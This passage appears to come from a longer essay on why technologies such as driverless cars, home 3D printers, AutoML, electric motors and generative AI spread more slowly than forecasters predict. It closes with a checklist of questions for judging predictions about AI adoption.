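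Google's cars had already driven 140,000 miles by 2010, with people ready to take over. That sounds like a lot until one compares it with how rarely human drivers kill anyone. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did so in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If deaths occur at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that a car is at least as safe as people are, testers need enough miles that a car no safer than a person would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

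(1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3 / *r*

Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the cars would need about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. Minor crashes are more common, so they give evidence sooner, but they are an imperfect guide to fatal ones.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who expect AI to spread slowly, contrast learning chess with learning to drive in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Driving software also improves through experience, but this took over two decades because developers could not safely put many more cars on the road at each round. AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal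 Technology*, points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may come from software that needs too much data. That is a fair answer about learning, but even if a car learned to drive in 20 hours, testers relying on road deaths alone would still need hundreds of millions of miles to show that it was safe.

Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in suburban Phoenix in October 2020, so on a generous reading Brin's forecast was about three years too early. Musk's forecast was completely wrong, since Tesla had no robotaxis in service that year.

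Waymo has grown quickly since then. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that paid rides rose tenfold in less than two years, from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000. By September 2026 the service had reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In October it was adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California for September, but Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their miles there without a passenger.

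Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, or 260 million a week. That is roughly 500 times Waymo's 500,000 a week, though Uber operates worldwide and its trip count includes deliveries. Anyone who predicted in 2015 that driverless taxis would be routine by 2020 was right that they were possible, but at least several years too early.

### Too little everyday need

A technique can work and cost little but still have few users because most people seldom want what it produces. A home 3D printer builds an object from a digital design by laying down melted plastic in layers. After an important patent expired in 2009, companies such as MakerBot sold printers to the public, and enthusiasts expected one in every home.

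Joshua Pearce and colleagues at Michigan Technological University gave the best argument for this in 2013. They chose 20 household objects, such as a phone case and a garlic press, that people could print from free designs, and compared the cost of printing them with shop prices. A family that printed 20 such objects a year would save between $300 and $2,000, so the printer would pay for itself within two years.

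Pearce and colleagues showed that people could save money by printing 20 objects a year, but not that they wanted that many. At the lower savings figure, each object saves $15, so a payback time of two years implies that the printer costs about $600. If a family wants only two of these objects a year, it saves $30 a year and the printer takes 20 years to pay for itself, which is probably longer than it will last.

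Stratasys, a maker of industrial printers, bought MakerBot in 2013 for about $400 million in shares, but the market soon shrank. In 2015 MakerBot laid off about a fifth of its staff and closed its shops, and at the end of that year its rival 3D Systems stopped making its home printer. Gartner's August 2014 forecast that consumer 3D printing was more than five years from mainstream use was much more accurate than the enthusiasts' predictions.

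Early 3D printers were also hard to use, but lack of skill was probably not the main reason most households didn't buy one. By the mid-2020s, good printers cost a few hundred dollars, calibrated themselves and sold well to hobbyists, yet most households still did without one. If difficulty had been the main obstacle, many more households should have bought printers once they became easy to use.

### Specialist work that moves elsewhere

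Automating the part of a job that looks hardest can leave a specialist just as necessary for another part. Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that builds models a company would otherwise hire an expert to build. Google launched its Cloud AutoML service in January 2018 for businesses with limited expertise. A year earlier, Gartner had predicted that more than 40% of data science tasks would be automated by 2020, and that "citizen data scientists", who do analysis alongside another job, would produce more advanced analysis than specialists by 2019.

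To predict which customers will close their accounts, the bank would use AutoML like this:

1. An employee uploads a table of past customers and picks the column to predict.
2. The software trains many models of different types and with different settings.
3. It scores each model on customers it kept out of the training.
4. It returns the best model, or a combination of several.

This works as advertised, but it can go badly wrong. Suppose the table has a column for whether the bank has sent a final statement. The bank sends final statements only to people who have closed their accounts, so the software will find a model with a nearly perfect score. That model is useless for current customers, because the column is always empty for them. The automatic search makes the problem worse because it keeps whichever model scores highest.

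Hospitals have had the same problem with a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One of the model's inputs, Narayanan and Kapoor write, was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The model did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

Someone therefore still has to decide what to predict, check what each column means and notice when a score is suspiciously high. Demand for such people grew. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 106,000 data scientists in May 2021 and about 193,000 two years later, though reclassified jobs may account for some of the rise. Gartner's forecast of 40% may still have come true, since employers can automate many of a specialist's tasks and also hire more specialists.

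In September 2024 Google began directing customers who wanted a custom text classifier to its Gemini language models, which they could prompt or fine-tune. The complaints manager can now classify text without an expert's help, as AutoML promised, but mainly because of prompting.

### Changes needed around the technique

Some techniques bring little benefit until people reorganise the work around them. The economic historian Paul David used the electric motor to make this argument in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990).

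In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Devine (1983) dates the first use of an electric motor in a factory to about 1884. By David's figures, motors still drove less than 5% of American factory machinery in 1899. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put the share at just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929.

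Many owners at first added electric motors to the equipment they already had. In this arrangement, called group drive, each motor turned a shaft that ran several machines, so the factory kept its old layout and gained little. The larger gains came with unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so they could be lighter buildings with a single floor. Managers could place machines in the order of the work and change one department without stopping the whole plant.

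Factory owners had good reasons to wait. Unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor, paid off best in a new building, and their old buildings were still usable. Electricity also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914. Once owners rebuilt, manufacturing output grew over 5% a year faster than labour and capital inputs, compared with less than 1% in the preceding three decades. David and Wright attribute part of this to other changes, especially the end of mass immigration, which raised wages and led firms to use workers more carefully. The motor is therefore a good example of a long delay, but the growth that followed can't be used to measure the gains from reorganisation alone.

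Firms may be at a similar point with AI. In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. At that rate, half a point a month, it would reach 50% in early 2031. But adoption seldom follows a straight line, and the survey figure measures how many firms use AI, not how much they use it, so a shop where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has reorganised its complaints department around AI.

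Software companies were among the first to adopt AI, and there is better data on them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared people who had started using AI tools with similarly active developers a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

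| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose 180%, but releases rose only 30%. More new apps also appeared in major app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. MIT Sloan's summary mentions both downloads and user reviews.

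Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by bottlenecks. People still have to review code and decide what to release, and more code does not replace that work. They estimate the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can stand in for another, at 0.25, which is low. In a simplified version with one stage, where code *X* and human work *H* both start at 1 and count equally,

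output = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code doubles and human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. With ten times as much code, it rises by 26%, and unlimited code adds almost nothing more. The equal weights are invented, but the example shows how a very large gain in one part of a job can produce a small gain overall.

The study compares people who chose to use the tools with people who did not, so other differences between the groups could affect the results. The researchers matched the groups on earlier activity and saw no sign that their trends differed beforehand. They could not measure software that companies write for internal use, so they may have missed some of the benefit.

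### The dispute over slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They argue that inventing methods, developing products and adopting those products each have their own speed limit. They reviewed about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They expect slow adoption to continue wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

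They also doubt that people are adopting AI unusually fast in ordinary work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Personal computers seem to have spread more slowly, reaching 20% of people within three years, but a computer cost far more than a chatbot and its owner may have used it for many more hours.

The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training to introduce a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without any of these. It cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures are good evidence that individuals don't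 wait for their institutions, but they don't measure hours of use, because a doctor who asked one question counts the same as one who asks all day. The AI Futures Project thinks time spent matters less than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose, since a single session could shape an important policy.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, calls slow diffusion an excuse for models that aren't good enough. He argues that companies hire people all the time, and that a model as capable as a person would be easier to take on, because it could read a firm's documents in minutes and the firm could copy it once it had worked well. If firms are slow to adopt today's models, he thinks it is mostly because the models lack abilities the work requires.

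Patel's view implies rapid adoption once the missing abilities arrive, while Narayanan and Kapoor's implies years of delay even then. The software data partly support both views. Gains in coding rose with each generation of tools and followed the timing of major model launches, so capability matters. But most of the gain in writing code did not carry through to released software. Patel could reply that a good enough model would also do the reviewing, but nobody can test that until such a model exists.

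Some positions fall in between. *Why I think AI take off is relatively slow* says that new technologies usually spread more slowly than even sophisticated observers expect, with electricity arguably taking up to forty years, but predicts that AI will spread faster. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's essay has significant flaws and understates how much superintelligent AI could change.

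### What helps a technique spread

In *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, the American sociologist Everett Rogers compared studies of how farmers, doctors and others took up new methods. He identified five features that affect how quickly a method spreads. The judgements about the two products in the table are rough.

| Feature | ChatGPT in late 2022 | Home 3D printer in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
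| Advantage over what people already do | Large for much everyday writing | Small, since shops sell most of the objects |
| Fit with existing habits | Good: users type ordinary sentences | Poor: few people design objects |
| Simplicity | High | Low |
| Ease of trial | Free in a browser | Usually only after buying a printer |
| Visible results | People shared its answers online | Printed objects were easy to show off |

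The printer did well only on the last feature, which may explain why it got so much publicity but so few buyers. Rogers reported that the five features account for 49% to 87% of the variation in how fast innovations spread. But researchers often asked people about the features after they had accepted or rejected the innovation, when that decision could affect their answers, so the figures probably overstate how well the features predict spread when someone has to judge them in advance.

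Even a useful technique that is easy to try can take years to spread. In the 1940s Bryce Ryan and Neal Gross interviewed 259 Iowa farmers about hybrid corn, which yielded about 20% more than ordinary corn. Farmers could try it on a small plot, and nearly all of them eventually adopted it, but on average they took about nine years to do so after first hearing of it.

Software can shorten this delay because a company can add a technique to a program people already use, so users don't have to decide to adopt it. Google did this with BERT in its search engine, and OpenAI did it with automatic reasoning in ChatGPT. This is the best reason to expect some AI techniques to spread faster than corn or motors did. Adding a technique to existing software helps much less when the technique needs a machine in the home, or when an organisation has to change its procedures to benefit.

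### Errors on the forecaster's side

The obstacles above concern the technique and its users. Forecasters add mistakes of their own, and the same ones recur across very different techniques.

The most obvious problem with such predictions is vague wording. "Driverless cars by 2020" came true for some residents of the Phoenix suburbs but for almost nobody else. Making a question precise, however, can narrow it so much that the answer is not very informative. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question about "human-machine intelligence parity" that depends on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters gave a 95% chance that AI would reach this parity by 2040. They may well be right, but their forecast is weak evidence of whether AI will be able to do a professional's job.

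People also tend to compare a new technique with ones they have heard of, which are mostly the ones that succeeded. Of the six techniques compared earlier, including GPT-3, two came into wide use within two years of their demonstration. Adding driverless cars, home 3D printers and AutoML lowers the share from 33% to 22%. Neither figure is a proper base rate, because the first list favors well-known techniques and the three additions were chosen because they stalled. To get a fair one, a forecaster needs to choose the techniques before looking at their outcomes, for example by taking every technique that won an award at one conference in 2018.

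It is harder to resist extrapolating from a demonstration. In May 2018 Google played recordings of Duplex, a system that phoned a hair salon and a restaurant and spoke convincingly with the staff. A year later, Google told *The New York Times* that people placed about a quarter of Duplex's calls, and that a person stepped in during about 15% of the rest. The software therefore completed about 64% of calls alone (0.75 × 0.85). The recordings had shown that Duplex could make such calls, but not how often it would succeed. Even ten successes in a row, with no calls left out, are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% at the 95% confidence level, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Recordings are weaker evidence still if a company picks only its best, because that leaves out the failures.

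Finally, forecasters may benefit from making a particular prediction. In 2002, Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues examined 258 large transport projects and found that costs had exceeded the estimates in nine out of ten, by 28% on average. Honest mistakes should have produced more overestimates, so they concluded that promoters had deliberately given low figures to win approval. Another explanation, which doesn't require dishonesty, is that governments tend to approve the projects with the most optimistic estimates. Either could apply to AI, where founders need money from investors, who prefer founders who promise early dates. Sceptics have an interest too, because their reputation depends on the technique spreading slowly.

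Forecasters with no stake in the outcome can still be wrong. The experts and superforecasters in the biology trial had no obvious reason to favour the models, yet they predicted a success rate five times too high. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters generally overestimate the effects of treatments in social science studies. Narayanan and Kapoor observe in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers, while AI manipulation of elections, which many had expected soon, did not happen.

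### Questions to put to a prediction

The prediction about continual learning in Patel's essay is a suitable one to test because he also uses GPT-3 as a precedent. Continual learning is a model's ability to keep improving from experience on the job, as an employee does. In December 2025 he wrote that AI companies would probably release something they call continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years.

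1. Who will be able to do what? Patel's first date is about outsiders getting an early version, and his second is about a level of ability. Neither says when office workers will succeed with it or how many will use it.
2. What result would prove it wrong? The companies choose what to call their products, so the claim about 2026 is easy to fulfil. The claim about human level needs a test, such as whether a model does a job as well as a new employee after three months of the same feedback.
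3. What will still require a specialist? At present, often the training itself. Patel describes a biologist who has to tell certain cells from similar-looking dots on slides. An AI researcher at the same dinner said that a model could easily learn this, but each laboratory prepares its slides differently and would need its own training. Continual learning would solve the problem only if the biologist could correct the model herself.
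4. How serious are rare failures? A model that learns from its users could also learn a mistake from one of them and repeat it many times before anybody noticed. That would matter more in a hospital than in a marketing department.
5. How often would people need it? Probably every day, because most jobs involve details that nobody has written down. On this question, continual learning does much better than the home 3D printer.
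6. What else would have to change? Firms would have to decide who may teach the model and whether its lessons may leave the company. Patel expects firms to take on capable models easily, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect worries about sensitive data to slow such learning down.
7. Which failures did the forecaster consider, and what does he gain? Patel's main comparison is with in-context learning, a success, but he draws a cautious lesson from it: GPT-3 showed in 2020 that it could be powerful, and developers are still improving it. He isn't selling a product in the essay, though he does call continual learning his "hobby horse", so he has some reason to overrate its importance.
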